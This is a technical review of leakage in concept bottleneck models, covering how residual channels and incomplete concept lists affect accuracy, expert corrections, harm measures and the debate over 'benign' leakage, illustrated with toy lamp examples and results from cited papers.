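An incomplete concept list lowers label accuracy most in models with little room for leakage. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained several designs on full concept lists and on short ones, which had 22 of CUB's 112 concepts and a tenth of the 85 in Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2).

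| Model | CUB, full list | CUB, short list | AwA2, full list | AwA2, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Standard bottleneck | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid with residual channel | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

With the short lists, the standard bottleneck lost 14.5 points on CUB and 11.2 on AwA2. The two designs with room for extra information lost at most 2.3 points and matched or beat the network without concepts.

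*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* tested the effect of leakage by removing it. On five tasks with deliberately incomplete concept lists, the paper trained each output to be predictable from its own concept alone. At the strictest setting, label accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower than an ordinary bottleneck model's on AwA2, CUB and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). On 3dshapes, it was 30%, compared with 100% for the ordinary model. The label in 3dshapes was one of four shapes, and the listed concepts, such as the object's colour, were almost irrelevant to it, so nearly all of the ordinary model's accuracy on that task had come from leaked information.

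Rounding the outputs has a similar effect. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding cut label accuracy to about 50% on two artificial datasets whose concepts carried no information about the label. But rounding also discards the encoder's legitimate uncertainty. On two other datasets, where the concepts were ambiguous, accuracy rose again when the researchers ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and used the rounded results from all the runs. So some of the accuracy lost to rounding does not come from leakage.

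Impurity can raise accuracy by providing a backup for an unreliable concept output. Suppose all three lamps are on the list, but the output for *b* is wrong one time in ten. The error matters only when *a* and *d* disagree, so the model gets 95% of the labels right. If the output for *a* also shows whether *b* is on, the head can use that information instead of the unreliable output and get every label right. Parisini and colleagues describe impurity as a possible error-correcting tool for this reason.

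The evidence on concept accuracy is mixed. In 2022, *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* reported that training the head on predicted probabilities improved label predictions but corrupted the concept predictions. But in the experiments with full and short lists, the hybrid had a higher average concept AUC than the standard bottleneck on the full CUB list (94.5% against 89.8%). This may be because a residual channel can carry label information outside the named outputs.

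### When the images change

Accuracy gained from leakage lasts only as long as the extra information stays reliable. Suppose the lamp model with the list {*a*, *b*} carries *d* in its output for *a* because light from lamp *d* makes lamp *a* look brighter. If someone moves the lamps apart, the output for *a* will be 0.05 or 0.85 regardless of *d*, and the head will always treat *d* as off. Label accuracy will drop from 100% to 75%, although every rounded concept output will still be right.

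Accuracy can even fall below the true-concept ceiling. If the encoder had relied on another cue for *d*, and that cue later reversed, the model would be wrong whenever *a* and *b* disagree, and its accuracy would be 50%.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this kind of failure by adding black and white specks to test images and then correcting concepts in random order. Once they had corrected every concept, the standard bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because each correction replaces an output with a fixed value. The embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy images, because a correction only selects one of its two vectors for a concept, and the encoder computes both from the noisy image. The researchers call this "leakage poisoning".

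The comparison after full correction is the most informative part of the experiment because it excludes ordinary mistakes about the concepts. Before any correction, with 5% noise and the short CUB list, the embedding model's accuracy was 24.1%, compared with 74.4% on clean images, but those mistakes account for part of the drop. The gap that remains after full correction must come from the other information in the vectors.

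The researchers also built a model that limits this information. Each concept has two fixed vectors and a part computed from the image. The model multiplies that part by 1 minus the entropy of its concept prediction, so the multiplier is 0.53 at a probability of 0.9 and zero at 0.5. On noisy AwA2 images with the short list, the model improved accuracy under correction by up to about 48% over the embedding model. It did not always recover the accuracy it had on clean images, and it depends on a person still being able to recognise the concepts in a degraded image.

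Espinosa Zarlenga argues that reliance on misleading cues is a general problem for neural networks, not one specific to concept-based models. That argument holds for accuracy before experts correct the model's concepts. But people choose concept-based models partly so that an expert can help when an image is hard to read, and leaked information can make that help less effective.

### Correcting a model that was already right

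Corrections can also fail on familiar images. The head of the leaky lamp model predicts "yes" if the output for *a* plus 0.8 times the output for *b* is above 0.9. Suppose only lamp *a* is on, and the outputs are 0.85 for *a* and 0 for *b*. The model correctly predicts "no". A person then confirms that lamp *a* is on by replacing 0.85 with 1. This raises the total to 1, and the prediction wrongly changes to "yes".

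The head responds to the 1 as it would to 0.95, which in training meant that *a* and *d* were both on. It responds to a 0 as if both were off. After the correction, the prediction always matches lamp *a*, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though no concept was wrong.

Verghese and colleagues would count this as harm, which they define as the model's average loss after a correction minus its average loss before it. If the loss is the error rate, the harm is 25 points. Parisini and colleagues use a different reference point:

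intervention score = accuracy of a head trained on true concepts − accuracy of the model after correcting every concept

In this example both accuracies are 75%, so the intervention score is zero. The table compares the two measures on four lamp models.

| Concept list and outputs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after correcting every concept | True-concept ceiling | Harm (points) | Intervention score (points) |
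|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*, *b*}, clean | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| {*a*, *b*}, output for *a* carries *d* | 100% | 75% | 75% | 25 | 0 |
| {*a*, *b*, *d*}, output for *a* carries *b*, and the head ignores the output for *b* | 100% | 75% | 100% | 25 | 25 |
| {*a*, *b*, *d*}, output for *a* is 0.4 or 0.6 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 25 | 25 |

Harm is the relevant measure for someone deciding whether to correct a particular model. The intervention score measures whether the model uses true concept values as well as a head trained on them would. A model can have a positive score without any harm, for example if corrections raise its accuracy from 60% to 70% when the ceiling is 75%. Publishing the ceiling and the accuracy before and after correction would let readers calculate both measures.

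As the first model shows, an incomplete list limits how much corrections can help but does not by itself make them harmful. In the third model, where the output for *a* carries a backup for *b*, correcting the output for *b* changes nothing, and correcting the output for *a* erases the backup. But impurity affects corrections only if the head uses it. If the output for *a* instead carried information about the irrelevant lamp *e*, a head that checked only whether that output was above 0.5 would lose nothing from the correction.

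The fourth model has neither leakage nor impurity, because its output for *a* is always 0.6 when lamp *a* is on and 0.4 when it is off. Its head adds five times this output to the outputs for *b* and *d*, and predicts "yes" if the total is above 3.5. This gives the right label for all eight combinations. But when a person replaces 0.6 with 1 or 0.4 with 0, lamp *a* outweighs the other two together. This is a counterexample to Parisini and colleagues' statement that poor results after correction always mean leakage. A low λ makes such cases more likely, because training then puts little pressure on the outputs to reach 0 or 1.

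### Harm in trained models

A model's accuracy before correction gives little warning of harm. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost the same concept and label accuracy:

| Dataset | Models | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular majority task | probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.990 | 0.00 |
| | logits, λ = 5 | 0.991 | 0.30 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 5 | 0.965 | 0.00 |
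| | logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.965 | 0.14 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.67 |

The last model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections only replaced its soft scores with exact zeros and ones. Its accuracy still fell to about 33%.

Parisini and colleagues correlated the intervention score with their two leakage scores on eight datasets to find out which kind of leakage was responsible. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, which measures label leakage, and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, which measures extra information shared between outputs. CTL had the higher correlation on seven of the eight datasets. They conclude that label leakage is usually the main problem and impurity a secondary one.

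The correlations are weak evidence for that ranking. The models differed in λ and in output type, and lowering λ tends to raise both CTL and ICL. Suppose only label leakage caused harm, and CTL had a correlation of 0.75 with harm and 0.9 with ICL. ICL would still correlate with harm at about 0.68. Label leakage can also produce impurity directly, as in the lamp examples. A better experiment would vary either label leakage or impurity while holding the other fixed, perhaps with handmade outputs that carry either the label or an unrelated concept.

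Other experiments show that leakage does not always prevent useful corrections. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary bottleneck models, while models trained to exclude extra information kept improving. On AwA2, where all the models had little extra information, corrections worked about equally well. But Espinosa Zarlenga found that several leaky designs on the 22-concept version of CUB benefited from corrections at least as much as an independently trained bottleneck. Others, including a hybrid with a large residual channel, barely improved. Those designs did not necessarily have this problem with the complete concept list, so the benefit of corrections depends on both the concept list and the training method.

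### Incomplete lists and harmful corrections

Verghese and colleagues measured how harm changes as a list becomes less complete, using hybrid models.

Their first experiment used artificial data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 unnamed ones, all continuous. The label depended on whether a weighted sum of the concepts, plus noise, was above zero. The researchers multiplied the weights of the unnamed concepts by ω and those of the named ones by 1 − ω, with ω ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. They trained 10,500 models and tested all 32 subsets of corrections and all 120 correction orders.

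The second experiment used the 80 lists of 50 CUB attributes described earlier. It trained three models for each list, two of them with extra training meant to make corrections safer, and tested 512 random orders of correction. The table shows how many standard deviations each measure of harm rose when ω, or the list's incompleteness score, rose by one standard deviation.

| Measure of harm | Artificial data (95% interval) | CUB (95% interval) |
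|---|---|---|
| After correcting every concept | 0.37 (0.30 to 0.43) | 0.13 (0.08 to 0.18) |
| Worst result after correcting only some | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) |
| Share of orders with harm along the way | 0.24 (0.20 to 0.28) | 0.19 (0.13 to 0.25) |

The paper says that incompleteness "strongly predicts" harm on CUB, but the association, though statistically clear, is small. Each list appears once with each kind of training, so squaring a figure for incompleteness gives the share of the variation associated with it. For harm after correcting every concept, that share is about 14% on the artificial data and 2% on CUB. The training method accounts for some of the rest.

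The average harm on CUB was also small. Without the extra training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the cross-entropy by 0.0198. If this was measured with natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right species fell by about 2%. In models without the extra training, 84% of correction orders on the artificial data were harmful at some point.

Verghese and colleagues suggest that the head learns which concept outputs and residual activations usually occur together, including the encoder's typical mistakes. A correction changes the concept output but not the residual activations, so the head may receive a combination unlike any in its training data. Partial corrections can have this effect even when the list of concepts is complete. If someone corrects "grey wings" but leaves a wrong score for "grey tail", the head receives scores that describe an unusual bird.

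There are two other possible reasons for the association. First, when ω is high, the named concepts matter less to the label, so correcting them helps less, and the measured harm rises even if the corrections do no more damage. The same applies to CUB lists made of uninformative attributes. Second, the CUB corrections came from the original annotations of individual photographs, which contain mistakes, so some may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Neither explanation rules out the one that Verghese and colleagues prefer, but an experiment that kept the named concepts fixed and varied only what was missing would test theirs more directly.

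### Why successful corrections can hide leakage

Parisini and colleagues found embedding models with severe leakage and an intervention score of zero. This can happen through alignment leakage, where a correct intervention selects the vector with more label information.

In a lamp model with the list {*a*, *b*}, for example, the "present" vector for *a* records whether at least one of the other two lamps is on, and the "absent" vector records whether both are on. The head copies the selected vector's answer. The label is "yes" if *a* and at least one other lamp are on, or if *a* is off and both others are on. Correcting a mistake about *a* therefore selects the vector with the right answer, so it always gives the right label.

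After correction this model is 100% accurate, 25 points above the true-concept ceiling. The correction works because the encoder has already calculated the answer for both states of lamp *a*, using a lamp that isn't on the list. Correcting *b* has no effect. The alignment leakage is the difference between the 0.811 bits that the "present" vector carries about the label among pictures with lamp *a* on and the 0.123 bits it carries among pictures with lamp *a* off.

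Embedding models can acquire this pattern because training includes random corrections, which reward the model for putting useful information in the vector that a correct intervention selects. In the datasets where Parisini and colleagues found alignment leakage, it was stronger when λ was high and random corrections were frequent. They suggest that similar mechanisms may help explain why embedding models trained this way perform well under intervention. Alignment leakage can't be the whole explanation, since they found none on three of the five datasets. A model whose two vectors carry the label equally would also do well after correction.

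### What the concept weights show

Leakage can make a concept look more important than it is. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease using the concept "increased tremors". The model's output for tremors may predict the disease well even if tremors themselves do not, because the output may carry other information from the patient's data.

They found this kind of distortion in their majority task. All three concepts matter equally to the label, but the trained head made the first one look more important than it was. The leaky lamp model has the same problem. A linear head can get every label right only if its weight for *b* is between 0.7 and 0.9 times its weight for *a*. Someone who read the weights would conclude that lamp *a* matters more, although swapping the states of *a* and *b* never changes the label.

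Impurity can distort the weights even when the list is complete. In the model with a backup for *b*, the head gives the output for *b* no weight because it gets that information from the output for *a*. Anyone reading the weights would therefore attribute lamp *b*'s effect on the prediction to lamp *a*.

Espinosa Zarlenga offers evidence that leakage doesn't have to distort the weights. He trained his hybrid model, which has 500 unnamed activations, with a method that rewards accuracy after correction. For each bird species, he then compared the five largest weights in the hybrid's linear head with those of an independently trained bottleneck. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independently trained bottlenecks with different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the method shared only 2.01 with the bottleneck.

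This shows that the hybrid gave its largest weights to much the same concepts as the bottleneck, but not how much its predictions depended on them. If all the inputs vary independently and by the same amount, 500 activations with a weight of 0.1 each affect the result as much as five concepts with a weight of 1 each. The unnamed activations probably mattered a great deal, since the hybrid was far more accurate than the bottleneck.

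### Explaining the model and explaining the task

A list of concept values faithfully explains a model if the values determine the model's prediction, and fully explains the task if they determine the correct label. An incomplete list cannot fully explain the task, whether or not the model is leaky. Espinosa Zarlenga makes this point in defence of leaky models, and argues that a partial explanation from an accurate model is more useful than one from an inaccurate model.

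The listed concepts can still faithfully explain a clean model's predictions when the list is incomplete. The clean lamp model with the list {*a*, *b*} always makes the same prediction for pictures where *a* is on and *b* is off. The leaky model predicts "yes" for some of these pictures and "no" for others, depending on lamp *d*. Someone who knows only which of the listed lamps are on can't tell why. Researchers can check for leakage by looking for inputs with the same rounded concept values but different predicted labels.

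Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the biopsy contains some clue about the spread, the model may encode it in its output for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also erase the information about spread, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

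A clean model would ignore the spread of the cancer, so its recommendations would be worse for some patients. But a doctor who saw that the spread wasn't on the list could check a body scan and adjust the recommendation. With the leaky model, the same adjustment might count the spread twice, because the doctor can't tell whether the recommendation already reflects it.

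## When leakage can be left in place

People who call leakage harmless may mean any of three things:

- **The information isn't excess.** A perfect output for "grey wings" predicts grey tails, because the two go together in real birds. By the definitions used here this is not leakage, and a comparison with the true concept values settles the matter.
- **The information is excess, but the head ignores it.** An output for lamp *a* may also show whether the irrelevant lamp *e* is on. If the head checks only whether the output is above 0.5, the extra information affects no prediction, although it could start to matter if someone trained a new head on the same outputs.
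- **The head uses the excess information, but a correction doesn't erase it.** In the biopsy example, the model would keep its clue about the cancer's spread in a separate channel, so a doctor could correct the tumour grade without losing the clue.

The dispute of 2026 is about leakage that the head uses.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept lists are normal. Annotating every image is expensive, and nobody can predict every concept that future tasks will need. If a list of animal attributes lacks "scales", a model will struggle with reptiles however well it recognises stripes and fur. No head that receives clean outputs can be more accurate than the true concepts allow, and people are reluctant to give up accuracy for interpretability. A usable model must therefore get the missing information from the input, and researchers should control where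 that information goes instead of trying to remove it.

The paper calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. The paper splits each concept's representation, Ĉᵢ, into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction overwrites and a part Rᵢ that it leaves unchanged. R denotes all the Rᵢ together. In a hybrid model, C̄ᵢ is the named output, and the residual channel is the Rᵢ shared by all concepts.

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
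- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −*i* means "all concepts except *i*". Sufficiency means that the leftover parts supply all the label information that is in the input but not in the true concepts. Localisation means that the part a person can overwrite adds as much label information to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the residual channel already held a copy of the wing colour, the output for wing colour would add nothing, and correcting that output might have no effect.

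In the lamp example, suppose a model has the list {*a*, *b*}, clean outputs and one residual unit that carries the label itself. Sufficiency holds because the unit supplies the missing 0.5 bits. Localisation, which is meant to exclude this kind of model, fails because the output for *a* adds nothing once the label is known, while the true *a* adds 0.311 bits to *b*.

Suppose the unit carries only lamp *d*, which is the ideal arrangement. Sufficiency again holds and localisation again fails. The output for *a* adds 0.5 bits for someone who knows *b* and *d*, while the true *a* adds 0.311 bits for someone who knows only *b*. The figures differ because the formula takes the residual into account on only one side, and lamp *a* is more informative to someone who also knows *d*. Espinosa Zarlenga describes benign leakage as necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable. As the formula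 stands, this model is a counterexample, since its labels are always right once the listed concepts are. The idea behind the formula still makes sense, but anyone who uses the formula as a test could reject a good model.

### The full-intervention loss

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to joint training. The training procedure replaces every concept output with its true value, runs the head again and measures the label loss:

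total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss + λ_int × label loss after correcting every concept

The last term is the full-intervention loss. In one embedding model, adding it made training about 10% slower.

The argument that it produces sufficiency takes three steps. After a full correction, the head receives the true concepts C and the leftover parts R. Its average cross-entropy can't be lower than H(Y | C, R), and a flexible, well-trained head reaches that value. This remaining uncertainty breaks down as follows:

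H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the task and the concept list, so the encoder can lower the loss only by raising I(Y; R | C). Because the encoder computes R from the input, this can't exceed I(Y; X | C). Minimising the loss therefore pushes R towards containing all the information about Y that the input has and the concepts lack.

The proof assumes that after a correction the head receives exactly the true concepts and an unchanged R, that the head can represent the real relation between these inputs and the label, and that training minimises the loss over the whole population. The experiments use linear heads, which can't represent some relations, such as whether two coins match. When the training set is limited, a low training loss may also not imply sufficiency, because a large residual channel can memorise examples. In a test on scene photographs with 717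 classes and about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga guarded against this by randomly switching off 75% of the residual activations during training.

The loss doesn't enforce localisation. In the lamp model, it reaches zero whether a residual unit carries the label or *d*. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to favour a unit that carries *d*, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. The head receives the true concept values during training, so using them should be easier than working out the same information elsewhere.

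There is some evidence for this. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network, overwriting 22 chosen units with true concept values when computing the full-intervention loss and using the concept annotations nowhere else. After training, correcting those units improved the species predictions, and their outputs predicted the matching concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. The head had evidently learned to use the units that people would overwrite. But localisation also requires that the rest of the network not duplicate the information in those units, which their AUC doesn't measure.

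### What the 22-concept test shows

The main experiment used seven of CUB's 28 groups of related attributes, chosen at random, which gave 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared a hybrid model with 500 residual activations and a λ_int of 5 to an independently trained bottleneck, which has very little leakage. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds, and the bottleneck identified 47.6%. Their average concept AUCs were almost equal, at 93.7% and 93.9%. The hybrid was also more accurate on average over the whole course of corrections. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the bottleneck was with all 22 concepts corrected, so it must have used information from outside those concepts.

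In the earlier comparison of weights, the bottleneck and the hybrid shared an average of 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species, almost as many as two bottlenecks with different random starts. Two random choices of five from 22 concepts would share about 1.1, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that anyone who calls the bottleneck interpretable should also call the hybrid interpretable.

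That conclusion goes too far, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the accuracy figures suggest that they often do here. On at least 25.7% of the test photographs, the hybrid is right and the bottleneck is wrong, although the hybrid's concept predictions are no better. Some of this difference arises because the bottleneck's head was trained without mistaken concept outputs. A standard bottleneck in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* reached 56.5% with a list of the same length. Compared with that result, the residual channel would still account for about 17 points.

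*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) separates two properties that the comparison of weights does not distinguish: whether people can follow how a head combines its inputs, and whether they know what those inputs mean. Suppose a linear head reads some named concepts and one unnamed unit that contains the label. The weights show that the answer comes from the unit, but nobody can say what the unit's value is based on.

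The proposed Sidechannel Independence Score directly measures how much the unnamed inputs affect the model's predictions. The model makes each prediction twice, once as usual and once with the residual channel replaced by values that don't depend on the photograph. In the simplest version, the second prediction is an average over the residual values in the training data. The score is the share of examples for which the two predictions agree.

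The score is 75% for the lamp model whose residual unit carries *d*, because the predictions agree whenever *a* and *b* match and half the time when they don't. If the unit carries the label and the head copies it, the score is 50%, the same as for guessing. The score distinguishes the two models even though both are 100% accurate. On the 22-concept task, it would measure how many of the hybrid's predictions depend on the 500 unnamed activations.

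The score is an estimate from a test set, and Debot and Marra overstate its precision. They give a margin of error of 2 percentage points for a score of 60% on 1,000 examples, but the formula they cite gives about 4.

In experiments, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the unnamed channel. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions reduced this reliance and made corrections more effective. Developers can adjust the penalty's weight to choose how much accuracy to give up for these improvements.

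Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the correction experiments on four other tasks, with broadly similar results. One of these, AwA2 with 9 of its 85 concepts, also shows why the location of the leaked information matters. Jointly trained bottlenecks without a residual channel were more accurate than independently trained ones before any correction. But their accuracy fell at first under simulated human corrections, because each true value overwrote an output that also held leaked information.

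### Whether a clean model can explain its predictions

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when its list of concepts is incomplete, so leaky models are no worse in this respect. This confuses explaining a model's prediction with explaining the correct label. Someone who has the bottleneck's 22 exact concept scores and its weights can recompute every species prediction, including the wrong ones. To recompute the hybrid's predictions, they would also need 500 unnamed numbers.

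The paper also calls most claims that leakage harms interpretability unfalsifiable, because they don't define interpretability. This criticism is fair for some of the literature. But the claim that inputs with the same concept scores always get the same prediction is precise enough to test, since two photographs with the same scores and different predictions would refute it.

The argument now depends on whether accuracy or a complete explanation matters more to the user. Someone who sorts bird photographs may well prefer 73% accuracy with a partial explanation to 48% with a complete one, but the doctor in the biopsy example needs to know what information the model's advice is already based on.

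### A correction that makes things worse

In October 2026, Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proved that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee that corrections are safe. They constructed a small model in which both conditions nearly hold, but a correct intervention can be made arbitrarily harmful.

The model has two fair coins. C is on the concept list, U is not, and each counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The label is a number:

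Y = C + *b* × U, with *b* greater than 1

The encoder gets C wrong with probability *p*. The residual unit records whether U differs from the encoder's output for C, and the head combines the unit with that output to recover U.

Suppose *b* is 10, C is 1 and U is 0, so the label is 1. The encoder wrongly outputs 0 for C, and the residual unit records "no difference". The head computes U as 0 and predicts 0, which is off by 1. A person then corrects the output for C to 1. The residual unit still records "no difference", so the head now computes U as 1 and predicts 11, which is off by 10.

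Correction changes the average squared error from *p* to *b*² × *p*, so the harm is (*b*² − 1) × *p*. With *p* at 1% and *b* at 10, the error rises from 0.01 to 1, and the harm grows without limit as *b* increases. Yet localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of 1. That shortfall shrinks towards zero as the encoder's mistakes become rarer.

The harm is unbounded because it is measured by squared loss. The error rate shows no harm, since the prediction is wrong in the same 1% of cases before and after the correction. Changing *b* from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the squared error but affects neither condition, because mutual information doesn't depend on how far apart the label values are. This matters much more for a model that predicts drug doses than for one that identifies birds and is judged by its accuracy.

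The theorem also does little to weaken the case for the full-intervention loss. A residual unit that carried U itself would make no errors after correction, so training with that loss would favour it over the unit in the proof. But the theorem does show that the two conditions can't serve as a guarantee. In particular, the ideal lamp model fails the localisation condition, while the model in the proof satisfies it.

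Codes like the one in the proof could arise naturally. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in which 100 classes form 20 groups of five. The groups served as the concepts, so the residual channel only had to identify the class within the group. If it did this by position, such as "third in the group", correcting a mistaken group would select the third class of the right group, which might have nothing to do with the photograph.

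### Harm along the way

The full-intervention loss covers only the case where a person has corrected every concept, but in practice people correct a few. Verghese and colleagues tested both cases on CUB with their 80 lists of 50 attributes, using hybrids with 32 residual activations.

With the full-intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts lowered cross-entropy by 0.0019 on average instead of raising it slightly. But in 91.2% of the sampled correction orders, correcting only some of the concepts was still worse at some point than correcting none.

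To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty on harmful steps, which they call the monotonic intervention loss. Training picks a random set of concepts to treat as already corrected, then corrects one more:

penalty = max(0, label loss after the extra correction − label loss before it)

Suppose the loss on one photograph is 0.20 at the start, 0.25 after someone corrects the wing colour, and 0.10 after they also correct the tail. The full-intervention loss includes only the final 0.10. The monotonic penalty is 0.05 for the first step and zero for the second. For each training batch, five steps are sampled, spread evenly from the first correction to the last, because 50 concepts have too many subsets to try.

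The penalty can change the residual channel and the head but not the concept outputs. Without this restriction, the model could reduce the penalty by changing its concept predictions, and concept errors did rise in the experiments on artificial data.

| Training on CUB | Change in loss after correcting all 50 concepts | Worst rise in loss after correcting some | Orders with a harmful state | Label accuracy | Concept error (mean squared) |
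|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | +0.0198 | not stated | not stated | 77.9% | 0.141 |
| Full-intervention loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% | 0.156 |
| Both | not stated | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% | 0.146 |

The share of harmful orders can make the harm seem larger than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average test loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any of its 49 partly corrected states. With the full-intervention loss alone, the worst rise was 0.0054. If the researchers used natural logarithms, this means the typical probability of the right species fell by about 0.5%, compared with about 0.04% when the penalty was added. These are averages over 2,374 test photographs, though, and could hide much larger harm to individual predictions.

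The benefit of corrections was also tiny. A fall of 0.0019 means that 50 corrections raised the typical probability of the right species by only about 0.2%, which is too little to justify an expert's time. The CUB corrections came from crowdworkers' noisy descriptions of single photographs, and the full-intervention loss had a weight of 1 instead of the 5 that Espinosa Zarlenga used for hybrids. Either could explain why these models responded so little.

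Corrections would never harm the predictions of a head that ignored the concepts, and its monotonic penalty would be zero. Low harm is therefore a good sign only if corrections also improve the predictions.

The penalty can even count against a model that responds correctly to a correction. Suppose the clean lamp model has the list {*a*, *b*} and only lamp *a* is on, so the label is "no". The encoder misses lamp *a*, and the head confidently predicts "no". When a person corrects *a*, the head should give "yes" and "no" equal probability, because the label now depends on *d*. Its loss on this picture rises from 0 to 1 bit, and the penalty counts the whole rise. Verghese and colleagues define harm by the average over all examples, which allows the loss to rise on some of them, but their penalty applies to each example separately.

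### The stricter view

Parisini and colleagues would not use a concept-based model if nobody can complete the list of concepts. They accept that a residual channel could in principle hold the missing information and leave the named concepts interpretable. But the model might bypass its concepts, and they point out that no general method exists for interpreting unnamed activations or using them safely in high-risk settings. Good results when concepts are corrected don't reassure them, because leaky embedding models also achieved such results.

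However, they found that some leakage is often unavoidable in soft bottlenecks, and they say it may be acceptable in some uses, particularly if λ is high and the head relies mainly on the concepts themselves.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* sets a stricter standard, under which each named output should carry only its own concept. It says that a resulting loss of label accuracy "should not be viewed negatively", because predictions then depend less on unnamed information.

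Even people who accept that trade-off may not be able to remove all the leakage. The paper's method trains each output to be predictable from its own concept. The paper reports how much the outputs reveal about factors left off the list, beyond what the listed concepts reveal. On simple, controlled images of a robot arm, the outputs of a standard bottleneck removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about left-out factors that affect the label, while those from the strictest version of the method removed none. On ordinary photographs, most of the extra information remained. The figure fell only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.8% to 2.4% on CUB.

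The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. As future work, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a separate variable for the label information that the concepts lack, so that the named outputs can stay free of it. Espinosa Zarlenga defends almost the same design. Neither side defends extra information inside the outputs that people correct. They disagree about how far a model can depend on a separate channel and still count as interpretable.

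This compromise is a poor fit for models built from written lists of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the case for benign leakage is strongest for these models, because such lists are always incomplete. But *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that linear models of this type stayed above 85% accuracy on a 100-class image task when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. Those models had no separate channel, so the information was in the named scores, where a correction would overwrite it.

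### Checks before accepting a leaky model

A developer who wants to keep a residual channel should first find out whether the task needs one. If a more flexible head, given the true concept values, performs as well as an ordinary network, the concept list isn't causing the performance gap. Debot and Marra point out that even with a complete list, a linear head will use the residual channel if the label depends on a combination of concepts the head can't represent, such as whether two concepts match.

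The next step is to test the named outputs for label leakage and impurity. Neither is benign there in the sense defended above, because corrections will erase them. For embedding models, the test has to cover both the probabilities and the vectors the head receives.

Zabounidis and colleagues use three swaps to show how the head uses the concepts and the channel. The first replaces the concept outputs with their true values, the second replaces them with the outputs for a different, randomly chosen input, and the third replaces the residual activations with random ones. The table shows the results of these swaps for three lamp models with the list {*a*, *b*}. In each model, the output for *a* is wrong one time in ten, and the random values come from another picture.

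| Residual unit carries | No swap | True concepts | Concepts from another picture | Residual from another picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp *d* | 95% | 100% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| The label, which the head copies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Whether *d* differs from the output for *a* | 95% | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |

The model whose unit carries *d* behaves as it should. True concepts raise its accuracy above 75%, the ceiling for *a* and *b* alone, and either kind of random value lowers it. The model that copies the label is the most accurate, but wrong concepts don't affect it, so its predictions don't depend on the concepts it lists. The model in the last row uses the same kind of code as the proof by Verghese and colleagues. Its accuracy falls to chance when it is given another picture's concepts, and correcting its mistakes about *a* doesn't improve its accuracy.

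When the list is complete, however, Zabounidis and colleagues expect random concepts to reduce accuracy to near chance and random residual activations to make little difference. If random residual activations make a large difference, the residual channel is repeating information that the concepts already supply.

The Sidechannel Independence Score also gives users a figure they can understand, the share of predictions that would stay the same without the channel. Nobody has established how high that share needs to be. In the biopsy example, a hospital might accept a model if unnamed information changes its recommendation for one patient in fifty, but refuse it if that happens for one in three.

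Developers should also test the corrections that people will actually make. If radiologists have time to check three concepts, developers should test the model after one, two and three corrections, in the order radiologists would make them. Developers should report the average change in loss, along with how many individual predictions went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right.

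Finally, all of these tests need repeating on degraded or unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred x-rays. On such inputs, leaked information can still cause the head to make wrong predictions after a radiologist has corrected every listed concept.
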